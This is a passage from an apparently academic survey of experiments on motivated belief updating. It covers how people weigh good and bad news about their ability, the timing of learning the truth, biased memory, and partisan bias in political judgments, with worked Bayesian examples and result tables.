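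Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used a wider range of comparisons. He asked 326 students in New York to judge the chances of four events. Two were unlikely dice rolls. The third was that the student had guessed the temperature on some past day to within five degrees Fahrenheit. The fourth was that the student had scored in the top 15% on a short maths and English quiz, although about 30% of students judged a stranger's score instead. For each event, students had a 50% chance of drawing a token that promised them $80 if the event had happened.

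Students then got three messages about each event, saying "yes, it happened" or "no, it didn't", and each message was right two times in three. A "yes" should therefore double a person's odds and a "no" should halve them. Let L₀ be the logarithm of her odds before a message and L₁ the logarithm afterwards. Coutts estimated the weights in

L₁ = δL₀ + y ln 2 after a "yes", and L₁ = δL₀ − n ln 2 after a "no".

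Someone who follows Bayes' rule has δ, y and n all equal to 1. A person whose y is larger than her n responds more to "yes" than to "no".

| Event | Weight on "yes" (y) | Weight on "no" (n) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dice | 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.48 |
| Two dice | 0.48 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| Temperature guess | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Own quiz score | 0.59 | 0.83 | −0.24 |
| Stranger's quiz score | 0.71 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

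Students were even more lopsided about dice, which have nothing to do with ability, than about their own quiz scores, so the quiz results alone don't show that people are harsh on themselves and fair to strangers. Coutts also compared all the cases in which students had a stake, either $80 or their own score, with those in which they had none. The difference between the two weights was −0.19 with a stake and −0.24 without one, and the gap between these figures could easily be due to chance.

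Coutts suspects that the mix of messages caused the lopsidedness. His events were rare, so 63% of the messages were "no", and students tended to discount whichever message they had received less often. In the last round, students who had received one "yes" and two "no" messages gave a "yes" a weight of 0.31 and a "no" a weight of 0.97. For students with two "yes" messages and one "no", the weights were 0.86 and 0.56. This might help explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Good and bad messages were about equally common in *Managing Self-Confidence* and in Eil and Rao's experiment, but good ones were rarer in Ertaç's. Coutts adds that the explanation may not fully apply to her experiment, since some of her feedback settled the question with certainty.

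His results are better evidence about money than about self-image. Only the quiz concerned students' self-image, and learning that they probably missed the top 15%, as most people do, is not very humiliating. The comparison between the two quiz rows is also imprecise, because only 95 students judged a stranger.

### Why comparing different events is risky

Most of these studies compared beliefs about the self with beliefs about something else, such as a robot, a stranger or a roll of dice. People usually start with different beliefs about the two, and this alone can make their responses to news look different.

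Suppose a woman gives every message its full weight but underweights her earlier belief, treating it as closer to 50% than it was (δ = 0.8). She does this on every topic and doesn't care which answer is true. The table shows her belief after one message that is right two times in three, with the Bayesian benchmark in brackets.

| Starting belief | After a good message | After a bad message |
|---|---|---|
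| 30% | 50% (46%) | 20% (18%) |
| 50% | 67% (67%) | 33% (33%) |
| 70% | 80% (82%) | 50% (54%) |

She seems to respond too little to good news and too much to bad news if she starts at 70% for herself, and the reverse if she starts at 30% for a stranger. A researcher who compared the two might conclude that she is pessimistic about herself, even though she made the same mistake in both cases.

Estimating δ removes this problem only if people's errors follow the equation. The errors of Coutts's students often did not. The students left their beliefs unchanged after 41% of messages, and were more likely to do so when they were already nearly certain. They also started with higher estimates for themselves than for strangers.

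Matching the starting probabilities helps, but the tasks still differ. A woman's belief about her own score is a hunch based on how the test felt, while a robot's chance is a number the experimenter gave her. She may hold the hunch more or less firmly than the number for reasons unrelated to pride. A better test would keep the event the same and change how much people care about it.

### Making the same test matter more

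Drobner and Goerg gave 419 people in Munich 15 puzzles like those in a standard IQ test, with 30 seconds to solve each. Participants estimated their chance of having scored in the top half of their session, then read one of two short articles. One described research showing that IQ predicts income and health, and the other research suggesting that IQ tests are a poor measure of intelligence.

Participants then got two messages about their scores, each with a two-in-three chance of being right, and gave a new estimate after each one. Drobner and Goerg told them they would not learn the truth during the experiment, because Drobner had previously found that the bias disappears when people expect to learn the truth immediately.

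The two groups started with similar beliefs, averaging 55.7% overall. Drobner and Goerg found that, by the end, people who had read that IQ matters were 4.8 points more confident than the others, adjusting for starting beliefs, gender and test scores (p = 0.026). They gave good messages a weight of 0.80 and bad ones 0.48, while the others weighted them almost equally, at 0.64 and 0.62.

People who had read that IQ matters were also more likely to ignore a message, or even move their estimate the wrong way, when the message was bad than when it was good. The other group made these mistakes about equally often after good and bad messages. Ordinary confusion would not explain this difference between the groups.

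It is less clear that the articles changed how people read the messages. Nobody gave an estimate between reading the article and getting the first message, so we can't tell whether reading that IQ matters made people more confident straight away. If it did, their estimates would have risen more after a good message and fallen less after a bad one, which would look like giving good messages more weight. Drobner and Goerg reply that such a boost should be about the same whatever messages people got, but the gap between the groups came mostly from people who got two good ones.

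| Messages received | People | Gap in final belief (points) | Standard error | Gap implied by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good | 116 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 3 |
| One of each | 194 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Two bad | 109 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4 |

The last column applies each group's weights to someone who starts at the average belief. The actual gaps don't match that column well, although the differences could be due to chance. So the pattern is not what one would expect from either an immediate boost or unequal weights. The overall effect of 4.8 points is more reliable than this pattern.

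Even an immediate boost would be interesting, because neither article contained information about the reader's own score. But some readers might have reasonably inferred something about their score from the article. A student with consistently good marks who reads that IQ predicts success has some reason to think she did well on the test, and a student with poor marks has reason to think the opposite. If students judge their own success accurately, these inferences should roughly cancel out. If they overrate it, they could become more confident without any new distortion.

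### Playing down the test

People can also protect their self-image by deciding that the test doesn't matter. At the end of the experiment, Drobner and Goerg asked participants how important such a test was for success in their studies and careers, and how hard they had tried. Among participants with equal scores, only chance determined who got more bad messages, but those who did thought the test less important and said they had tried less hard.

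Drobner and Goerg estimate that two bad messages lowered people's ratings of the test's importance for their studies by about 90% of the difference between the two articles' effects. For careers, the figure was about half.

Part of this could be explained without motivated reasoning. A woman with good evidence that she is clever, such as years of high marks, should doubt a test on which she seems to have done badly. Drobner and Goerg argue that this can't easily explain the answers about effort, because people should already know how hard they tried. But people don't know how hard others tried, and someone who gets a poor result may honestly guess that she wasn't concentrating.

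People played down the test mainly if they had updated their beliefs more pessimistically than Bayes' rule implies. Those who had been neutral or optimistic hardly did so. Drobner and Goerg take this to mean that dismissing the test and misjudging one's score are substitutes, so someone who has done the first has less need to do the second. If so, an experimenter who measures only beliefs about the score will miss some of the distortion. She could limit this by using a test that people find hard to dismiss.

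### Real news and hypothetical news

Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, kept the test and its importance the same but varied whether people received news about themselves or only considered what they would think if they received it.

Participants in Bonn took an IQ test with 29 questions. Their scores gave them a rank from 1 (the top tenth) to 10 (the bottom tenth) relative to 300 earlier test-takers, but they didn't know their rank. They divided 100 points among the ten ranks to show how likely they thought each one was. On average, they expected a rank of about 4.6, but the true average was about 5.5.

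Kozakiewicz then described two boxes of ten balls. Box 1 held one ball for each number from 1 to 10. Every ball in Box 2 had the participant's own rank on it, so for someone ranked fourth it held ten fours. The computer picked one of the boxes with equal probability, drew a ball from it and showed the participant the number. She had to say how likely it was that the ball came from Box 2 and was therefore informative about her rank.

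Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her rank is 3, and she sees a three. In 200 cases like hers, the computer would pick each box 100 times. Box 1 would produce 10 threes, and Box 2 would produce 20, because she expects to be ranked third in 20 of those cases. So 20 of the 30 threes come from Box 2, and she should answer 67%. In general, if she gives a rank the probability p, she should answer

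p / (p + 0.1).

If she thinks rank 6 is also 20% likely, she should answer 67% for a six too. But if she wants to believe she is clever, she may convince herself that the three is her real rank and that the six is a random ball. Answers of 72% for the three and 62% for the six would show a bias of 10 points.

People in the control group did the same task without seeing a ball. For each of the ten numbers, in random order, they said how likely a ball with that number would be to have come from Box 2. The computer later drew a ball, and their answer for its number determined whether they won €12. People in the main group also had to think about every possible number before they saw their ball.

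Kozakiewicz analysed 301 people who saw a real ball and 101 who considered hypothetical ones. She counted 1, 2 and 3 as good news, and focused on numbers the person had originally thought possible. People who saw a real ball were about 10 points more likely to attribute a good number to Box 2 than a bad number, after adjusting for what Bayes' rule implies. People who considered hypothetical balls showed no such bias.

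This comparison avoids the main problem with comparisons to robots and strangers, because people in both groups judged their own rank, starting from their own beliefs about it. The result also doesn't depend on clever people drawing better numbers, because Kozakiewicz found much the same bias among people whose ball came from Box 1, which was unrelated to their ability.

She thinks earlier studies may have missed the bias because the news they gave participants was too mild. Learning that one is in the bottom tenth hurts more than learning that one is in the bottom half.

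The groups may also differ because someone who answers ten questions in a row can settle on a rule and apply it to good and bad numbers alike, while someone who answers only one has no chance to do so. Kozakiewicz found similar results when she used only the first five answers from the control group, which makes this explanation less likely. Comparing only each person's first answer would test it more directly.

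### News that is too good to be true

The result is weaker when the analysis includes people who drew a number they had thought impossible. Such draws were common because half the balls were random and many people had given no points to several ranks.

| Numbers included | Bias with real balls | Bias with hypothetical balls | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the person thought possible | 9.9 | −0.3 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
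| Also those one rank away | 8.9 | −1.9 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Also those two ranks away | 8.0 | −0.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| All numbers | 5.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Someone who was sure she wasn't ranked first should be certain that a ball numbered one came from Box 1, which is a good reason to analyse such cases separately. But people who had given a rank no points still thought, on average, that a real ball with that number had about a 15% chance of having come from Box 2. They seem to have meant that the rank was very unlikely rather than impossible.

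The bias reversed for numbers more than one rank outside what people had expected. People who saw real balls were about 14 points less inclined than the control group to trust good numbers over bad ones. Kozakiewicz suggests that people dismiss news that is too good to be true. Only 20 people drew a surprisingly good number, so the reversal may not hold up in a larger sample.

If this finding holds up, it is a problem for theories in which people choose pleasant beliefs. Under the belief-choice formula, surprising praise should be as tempting as any other praise. In Caplin and Leahy's *Wishful Thinking*, where desire multiplies the odds, people should barely shift a belief that starts near zero, but they should not shift it away from what they want. Fear of disappointment could explain the reversal, since Kozakiewicz's participants would be able to look up their results a week later.

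### Pleasure, motivation or boasting?

Drobner and Goerg, like Kozakiewicz, interpret their results as evidence of belief-based utility. On this view, people enjoy thinking that they are clever, so they distort evidence to keep thinking it. The experiments are good evidence for a motive tied to the self, but motives other than this enjoyment could have produced the same results.

One reason to protect a belief in one's own ability is self-motivation. A student who believes in her ability is more likely to keep studying when she is tempted to stop, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. If she reads that IQ predicts income, she has more reason to protect that belief. Another reason is the wish to impress other people, which is easier if she sincerely thinks she did well. Reading that IQ matters makes a high score a better thing to boast about.

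Kozakiewicz argues that people were biased only about real balls because only real news changes how they feel. But considering a hypothetical ball doesn't change what a person will believe about herself tomorrow, so it can't help her study or impress an employer either. All three motives therefore predict bias only with real balls.

The fact that students play down the test doesn't help separate the motives either. Deciding that IQ is unimportant may soothe a student's pride, but it may also keep her from giving up on her degree, or give her something to say when a friend asks how she did.

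Kozakiewicz also surveyed participants about their emotions. Negative emotions about the test did not predict how much people trusted the ball when the number was close to what they expected, but when the number was surprising, people who reported more negative emotions trusted the ball more in general. Neither result shows that people with stronger feelings were more biased towards good news, which would be the most direct evidence for her interpretation.

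The wish to persuade can inflate confidence, as Schwardmann and van der Weele found in *Deception and Self-Deception*. Soldà, Ke and colleagues found the same effect in *Strategically delusional* (2020), and also let people gather information about their own performance. Those who expected to persuade someone searched in ways likely to bring flattering feedback, and the extra confidence made them more convincing.

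Neither Drobner and Goerg nor Kozakiewicz asked participants to persuade others, so boasting could explain their results only if participants were preparing for conversations outside the laboratory. Kozakiewicz also lists Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment among those in which people responded about equally to good and bad feedback. Perhaps people who expect an audience inflate their beliefs before they get feedback, rather than misreading it.

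*Managing Self-Confidence* offers some evidence against self-motivation as the explanation. Many participants were averse to learning about their ability, and those whom the random messages had made less confident were more likely to be averse. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts the opposite, because confident people have more motivation to lose.

The result is easier to explain with ego utility, at least in Rabin's version, where the pleasure of Henrik, the widget maker, is the square root of his belief in his talent. If Henrik starts at 70% and learns the whole truth, his average pleasure falls from 0.84 to 0.70. If he starts at 40%, it falls from 0.63 to 0.40, so he loses more when he is less confident. But Kőszegi's version, in which people are satisfied once they think they are probably good enough, predicts that discouraged people will want more information. The result therefore favours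 Rabin's version over Kőszegi's, and it concerns whether people avoid news, not how they interpret it.

To separate the motives, an experimenter could add conditions in which they would lead people to prefer different beliefs. Before people get their messages, she could tell a random half that they will later take the kind of pass-or-fail test that Bénabou and Tirole suggest, with a prize large enough to matter. Confidence makes people slack off on such a test, so those trying to motivate themselves should prefer to believe that they did badly. Alternatively, the experimenter could pay people for convincing a partner that they had scored poorly.

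| Added condition | Ego utility favours | Self-motivation favours | Persuasion favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later test on which confident people slack off | Good news | Bad news | Good news |
| Payment for convincing a partner that one did badly | Good news | Good news | Bad news |

Several motives may operate at once, so the bias might shrink in one of these conditions without reversing. The experimenter should compare each group with people who get the same messages but have no later test and no partner to convince. If the bias in both conditions were the same as in this comparison group, ego utility would be the most likely explanation.

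## Does bias depend on when the truth will be revealed?

A person can enjoy a flattering belief only until something proves it wrong. If people distort news about themselves because the resulting belief is pleasant, they should distort it less when they will learn the truth within minutes than when they will never learn it. An experimenter can vary whether and when people learn the truth while keeping the test, the messages and the reward for accuracy the same.

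The version of the belief-choice formula that allows for disappointment, b = p + [a − d(1 − p)]/(M + 2c), predicts that bias depends on when the truth will be revealed. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of having done well on a test, with M = 2 and c = 1. If she will never learn her result, she can't be disappointed, so d is zero, and with *a* at 0.2 she puts her chance at 55%. If she will learn it almost at once, she has no time to enjoy her belief, so *a* is close to zero. With *a* at zero, she puts her chance at 50% if she doesn't mind disappointment, but at 42.5% if d is 0.6. As the truth approaches, the bias should therefore vanish if only pleasure matters, but turn into pessimism if people also fear disappointment.

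### Minutes or never

Christoph Drobner thought that timing might explain why psychologists and economists had reached different results. *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution* lists 15 studies from psychology and neuroscience in which participants could not expect to learn the truth during the experiment. All but one found that people favoured good news. Only two of eight economic studies of performance on a task, where participants might expect to learn the truth promptly, clearly found the same. Of these eight, only Coutts had told participants to expect a prompt answer. The two sets of studies also differ in many other ways, so Drobner varied the timing himself.

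He gave 200 students in Munich an intelligence test of 15 puzzles and put them in groups of four. Each student stated her chances of having come first, second, third and fourth in her group. He then told half the students that they would find out their rank by the end of the session, and the other half that they never would. Each student then heard whether she had beaten one randomly chosen member of her group, and stated her chances again.

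Suppose a student initially thinks all four ranks are equally likely, so her expected rank is 2.5. The top student always beats a random group member, the second does so two times in three, the third one time in three, and the last never. Good news should therefore change her probabilities to 50%, 33%, 17% and zero, which improves her expected rank by 0.83, to 1.67. Bad news should worsen it by the same amount.

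Drobner estimated the slope between students' actual changes in belief and the changes Bayes' rule implies. A slope of 1 would match the rule. The last two columns below apply his estimates to the student who started with equal chances.

| | Slope, good news | Slope, bad news | Ranks moved, good news | Ranks moved, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will never learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
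| Will learn it by the end | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian benchmark | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Students did lower their expected rank after bad news, by about a third of a place. The slope was only 0.08 because they lowered it by much the same amount whether the news should have changed their minds a little or a lot.

The gap between the slopes for good and bad news was statistically significant among students who would never learn their rank (p = 0.004) but not among the others (p = 0.729). To show an effect of timing, however, the two gaps must also differ from each other. Drobner's figures imply a difference of 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.39, which falls just short of conventional significance. The two groups also hardly differed in overall confidence. Students who would never learn their rank ended up 0.05 of a rank more optimistic than Bayes' rule implies, and the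 others 0.01, with neither figure reliably different from zero.

As in Drobner and Goerg's later experiment, the announcement could have changed students' beliefs before they got their message. Drobner replies that a general boost to confidence would have shown up after good news as well as bad. The two groups responded similarly to good news and differed mostly in how they treated bad news.

Students who would never learn their rank also adjusted their opinion of the test. Among those with equal scores and equal initial beliefs, good news multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for the test's importance to studying and by about 3.2 for its importance to work. Among students who expected to learn their rank, the news made no reliable difference to these ratings.

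### A second look at the same data

Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran the analysis, reproduced every result and found no coding errors. Controlling for age, gender and field of study changed little. They also checked whether students had understood the message, which ruled out last place for anyone who had beaten a member of her group and first place for anyone who had lost to one. Of the 200 students, 87 gave some probability to a rank that their message had ruled out.

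Without those students, the slopes in the group that would never learn their rank were 0.74 for good news and 0.44 for bad, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. These estimates imply that the student who starts with equal chances would move about 0.7 of a rank after either good or bad news, so the bias disappears. The effect of good news on the test's rated importance was also no longer significant. But only 59 students remained in this group, too few to rule out a sizeable bias.

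Excluding these students may also remove some of the people Drobner was trying to study. A student who has lost to someone in her group and still gives herself a chance of first place may be confused, or she may be unwilling to give up the idea of coming first. Among students who would never learn their rank, 25 of the 50 with bad news made this kind of error, compared with 16 of the 50 with good news. Among those who would learn it, 23 made the error after bad news and 23 after good news. The difference between 25 and 16 could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect from motivated reasoning. Confusion must still account for many of the errors, since they were common even among students with good news, who had no reason to want to come last.

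Batmanov and Grigoryeva show that the original result depends heavily on students who either misunderstood the message or resisted it, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. They say their analysis does not invalidate the original findings.

### Guarding against disappointment

Other research suggests that people become less optimistic as the time to learn the truth gets closer. Drobner cites a review by Sweeny and Krizan, which reports that voters become less confident in their preferred candidates as election day nears. In a study by Taylor and Shepperd, people thought they were more likely to have a serious medical condition if they expected to get their test results soon.

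If Drobner's students had been guarding against disappointment in this way, those about to learn their rank should have ended up more pessimistic than Bayes' rule implies. Their average expected rank was 2.44, and the Bayesian figure was 2.45. The estimate is precise enough that average pessimism of more than about 0.08 of a rank is unlikely. These students showed no sign of pessimism overall, though small biases from hope and fear could have cancelled out.

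Fear of disappointment may still matter when people have more to lose. Ranking third out of four strangers in a half-hour laboratory session is a mild disappointment compared with a serious diagnosis, so a fair test would need a result that people dread.

### A truth four weeks away

Drobner compared only the two extremes, learning the truth within minutes and never learning it. Most beliefs that matter fall somewhere in between. A student will eventually get her exam results, and a worker will eventually find out whether she saved enough for retirement.

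Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, gave participants a similar puzzle test and noisy messages about their relative performance, then revealed their true rank four weeks later. Participants gave unfavourable messages less weight than favourable ones, even though they knew they would eventually learn the truth. This fits the pleasure account, because people can enjoy a belief for weeks before it is corrected.

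Other experiments on news about ability fit the pattern less neatly.

| Experiment | When people could learn the truth | Bias towards flattering news |
|---|---|---|
| Drobner | By the end of the session | None found |
| Thaler | By the end of the session | Yes |
| Kozakiewicz | A week later | Yes |
| Cordes and colleagues | Four weeks later | Yes |
| Drobner | Never | Yes |

Thaler's result counts against the idea that bias disappears when the truth is imminent. His participants knew they would see the answers before they finished, but still favoured flattering news about their performance. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, people facing electric shocks leaned towards the safe pattern even though any shock would come within eight seconds. Eight seconds of dread may matter more to someone than half an hour of thinking she came second on a puzzle test. On the pleasure account, bias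 should depend on how strongly people feel during the wait as well as on how long it lasts.

### Remembering a better result

Learning the truth ends a flattering belief only if the person remembers what they learned. If people interpret bad news correctly but later forget it, as Bénabou and Tirole's model allows, an experimenter who measures beliefs right after giving feedback will find no bias.

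In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) gave people feedback on a test of cognitive ability and followed their beliefs over the next month. Bad feedback lowered people's opinion of themselves at first, but this effect faded, while the effect of good feedback lasted. People remembered the feedback accurately straight afterwards, but a month later they recalled good feedback better than bad.

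Rewarding accuracy reduced the bias. This suggests that at least some people could still retrieve the bad feedback when they had a reason to try, since money can't restore a lost memory. In the loss experiments, too, larger rewards helped only when people could improve their answers by trying harder.

Cordes and colleagues also found motivated memory, but only among participants who saw the task as relevant to their self-image. This supports Zimmermann's interpretation, since ordinary forgetting should not depend on how much the task matters to a person's self-image. But people who care about such tasks may also have different memory habits in general.

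Memory could also explain how people stay overconfident even when they repeatedly learn the truth. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied 239 managers at a chain of food and drink shops. Every quarter, the company ranked its managers and paid them bonuses based on rank, typically about 22% of their basic pay. Each manager received the full ranking and discussed it with a superior. The researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would reach that quarter, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. They also offered $1.50 to managers who could recall, to within ten places, a rank they had learned about two months earlier.

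Many people can rationally expect to do well if their past results were encouraging, so the researchers compared the managers' predictions with what those results implied. Using a statistical model based on the previous eight quarters, they found that 48% of the 77 managers with a long enough record were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. Experienced managers were no better calibrated than newer ones, which is hard to explain if managers were learning from their results in the ordinary way.

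Managers with the best results remembered them accurately. The rest often misremembered theirs, mostly recalling a better rank than they had achieved. Simple forgetting would not produce this pattern, since managers in the middle of the ranking could have erred in either direction. The managers who most overestimated their past rank were also especially likely to be overconfident about the coming quarter.

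This does not prove that flattering memories cause overconfidence, because the causation could run the other way. A manager who has forgotten her rank may guess it from her general opinion of herself. If she overrates her ability, she will guess too high, even with no wish to deceive herself. When Huffman and colleagues added biased memory to a model of rational learning, its predictions came close enough to the managers' that the researchers could no longer reject it. They could reject the versions without biased memory. Biased memory could therefore account for the overconfidence, but this result does not show what biased the memory.

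Fernbach and Walters (2021) found a similar link when they surveyed about 900 investors in three studies. The investors remembered their past investments as better than they were, and the researchers think this makes investors overconfident about their future returns.

In tests of timing, the pleasure of a belief doesn't necessarily end when the truth is revealed, because people can misremember what they learned. A manager who expects her next ranking in a few weeks can look forward to a good one, and if it is bad, she may remember it as better within a couple of months. Huffman and colleagues suggest that misremembering could also soften the pain of disappointment. Drobner's students had to see their rank at the end of the session, but they could still misremember it later.

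### Which motives need time?

In his dissertation, *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, Drobner (2025) interprets the timing result as evidence that people distort news when they have time to enjoy the resulting belief. He expects overconfidence to matter most in decisions such as saving for retirement, where people act on their beliefs decades before they learn whether they were right.

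However, distorted beliefs can have benefits other than enjoyment that also take time. A student who distorts her beliefs to keep herself studying gains nothing if she will learn her true rank before she next studies. Someone who wants to impress an employer gains little from a belief they will have to give up before the interview. Drobner acknowledges in the original paper that self-motivation or persuasion could explain his results. The timing also can't separate comfort about the future from ego utility, since learning the truth would interrupt both. His students were judging their own intelligence, so ego utility is the more natural explanation of the two.

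An approaching answer may instead make distortion harder. The reward for accuracy was the same in both of Drobner's groups, but someone about to be proved wrong may check her reasoning more carefully, much as Brunnermeier and Parker's academic rethinks her schedule when a deadline appears. In the formula, that would raise *c* and leave *a* unchanged. A smaller bias alone therefore doesn't show whether people took less pleasure in the belief or reasoned more carefully.

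More care should bring responses to both good and bad news closer to Bayes' rule. In the full sample, students who expected to learn their rank were closer to Bayes' rule only for bad news, which favours the pleasure account. But once Batmanov and Grigoryeva removed the students who had believed in an impossible rank, the slopes for those who expected to learn their rank were 1.11 for good news and 1.05 for bad, both very close to Bayes' rule. Both slopes were lower among students who would never learn their rank. This looks more like care, although with so few students the difference for good news could be due to chance.

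To separate pleasure from persuasion as motives, a researcher could reveal a participant's rank only to the person she will later try to impress. The participant could still enjoy believing she ranked well, but the belief would no longer help her persuade that person. To test for self-motivation, the researcher could fix the date when participants learn their rank and vary whether they have a task before then that confidence would help them do.

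Beliefs unrelated to ability provide another way to test whether people distort evidence for comfort. In *Motivated Procrastination* (2024), Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy gave people four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length. When the experiment left more room for motivated reasoning, people became more optimistic about the task and put off more of the work. The optimism came from biased memory, and the researchers conclude that it could persist even when people eventually learn the truth. Expecting a short task is pleasant but doesn't flatter the worker, so self-image is an unlikely motive. But the belief also gives people an excuse to delay, so comfort may not be the only motive.

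## Do political beliefs follow identity, comfort or prior opinion?

Expecting a tedious task to be short is comforting because it lets a worker enjoy putting it off. But partisans often believe things that should make them miserable, such as that murder is rising or that prices are about to soar. If party loyalty leads people to such beliefs, identity must sometimes outweigh comfort. Loyalty may not be the cause, though, because Democrats and Republicans also follow different news and start from different opinions. They could therefore disagree about new evidence even if they didn't care which answer was true.

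### Trust in party-friendly news

Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* gets round this difficulty by telling people only whether the truth lies above or below their own median guess. In June 2018 he ran it with 987 Americans who had passed his attention checks. Nine of the questions were political. They covered the murder rate under Obama, upward mobility, racial discrimination in hiring, girls' maths grades, refugees and crime in Germany, scientists' views on climate change, Australia's gun laws, the party loyalties of journalists, and whether Democrats or Republicans had done better on the earlier questions. For each one, Thaler decided in advance which answer suited which party. A high murder rate under Obama suits Republicans, for example, and a low one suits Democrats. (The rate hardly changed, going from 54 to 53 per million.)

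The 897 people who preferred one party rated messages that suited it 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. The bias was clear on eight of the nine questions. The gap grew with the strength of party preference, from about 4 points for someone with almost no preference to 14 points for someone who rated one party at 100 and the other at zero. Ratings of messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between those for welcome and unwelcome messages, so people seem to have trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. The gap was smaller, at 5.4 points, on the political questions that Thaler later used to compare party loyalty with comfort.

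As with the leukaemia question, the result depends on people's guesses being their true medians. A Republican with no motive to distort the evidence would still trust a "higher" message about murder more if she had moderated her guess to seem reasonable, or if the message made her think again and remember her party's arguments. Thaler found no sign that people moderated their guesses on neutral questions, and they spent about as long on friendly messages as on unfriendly ones. These findings make such explanations less likely, but people might moderate their guesses only on political questions.

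Thaler also asked each person for a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Someone who has distorted her beliefs about crime in one direction will centre her range on the wrong number, so it should miss the truth more than half the time.

| Question | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Political, asked of moderates | 48.8% |
| Political, asked of strong partisans | 44.2% |
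| Own performance | 42.0% |
| A random number from 0 to 100 | 54.6% |

People were slightly too cautious about the random number, so a general habit of giving narrow ranges doesn't explain the errors on the other questions. But moderates and partisans differed by only 4.6 points, so party loyalty accounts for a modest amount of overconfidence on these questions.

The messages also polarized participants. Half of them could revise their guesses, and they were more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the average guess than one that moved them towards it. The difference disappeared once Thaler controlled for how much they trusted each message. Two people who read the same newspaper could therefore end up further apart, because each believes the parts that suit their side. Thaler expects clear evidence to bring people closer together, since in his model motives add to the evidence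 without replacing it.

Past bias may also explain some of what partisans already believe. Thaler measured how much more each person trusted Republican-friendly messages than Democrat-friendly ones. This difference accounted for 13% of the variation in how Republican people's original guesses were, while age, sex, race, education, income, religion and home state together accounted for 7%. These are correlations, and they leave most of the variation unexplained.

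### What a prior opinion can explain

Most earlier experiments on partisan bias used information that a Bayesian would update on. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, they vary which party endorses a piece of information. Both designs change the reader's motive, but also change other things that a reader with no motive would take into account.

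A voter who is 80% sure that a gun law reduced murders should trust a study more if it supports the law, just as Anna trusted a magazine more because it endorsed her diet. If the voter knew as little about the study as Anna knew about the magazine, she would trust a supporting study 33 points more than an opposing one, even with no motive to favor either. That gap is far larger than the one Thaler found. A party's endorsement is also informative, because a voter who has usually agreed with her party has some reason to expect that she would agree with it about a policy she has never heard of.

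In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) build on a formal treatment by Little and argue that if people's wishes affected only their original opinions, hardly any experiment could detect the effect. They find this kind of bias less worrying because people who process new evidence correctly should eventually agree.

The critics have persuaded many political scientists. For instance, *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) holds that earlier work does not justify the claim that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive.

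Giving people a new allegiance at random avoids the objection. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski did this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, more than 600 Americans took a sham personality test and were then randomly assigned to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They judged whether statements were true, such as one that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because assignment was random, the two teams knew about the same amount, but members still more readily accepted statements that favoured their own team.

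This is good evidence that allegiance can bias people's answers even when they don't differ in knowledge. It is weaker evidence about their beliefs, since people can easily call a statement true to show support for their side without believing it.

### Learning the party's position first or last

Little and Nunnari wanted a test for ordinary political arguments, whose strength nobody can measure. They used the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same belief from two pieces of information regardless of their order.

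Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposal is good. Her party's endorsement doubles the odds, and an argument against the proposal halves them, so she should finish at 50% whichever she hears first. Now suppose she ignores unwelcome arguments once she knows what her party thinks. She finishes at 67% if she hears the endorsement first, but still at 50% if she hears the argument first, because she doesn't yet know that it is unwelcome.

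In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions, including one on ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either party's politicians as supporters, and they chose which at random. People rated arguments as better when they matched their own side's position, and their party's endorsement affected how they intended to vote more than twice as much as an argument did. Many earlier studies would have counted both results as signs of bias. But the endorsement had no more influence when people saw it before the arguments. Its estimated effect was one point smaller when it came first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

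The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, intended support for the proposition was about 7% higher in the group told to defend it than in the group told to attack it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. In the lawsuit experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, people also disagreed more if they knew their roles before reading the file. Beliefs began to diverge as people read each piece of information, and this divergence accounts for about half of the effect of knowing their side first. Little and Nunnari found no reliable effect on what people remembered.

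They conclude that arguing may matter more than partisanship for motivated reasoning, which fits the persuasion motive better than comfort or loyalty. But ranked-choice voting is a less engaging subject than crime under Obama, and few voters tie their identity to it. The test would also miss people who reinterpret what they have read once they learn their party's position, because they would be equally biased whether they learned it before or after reading. The null result is therefore convincing for unfamiliar proposals, but it doesn't contradict Thaler's results on familiar topics.

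### Asking people how they would react

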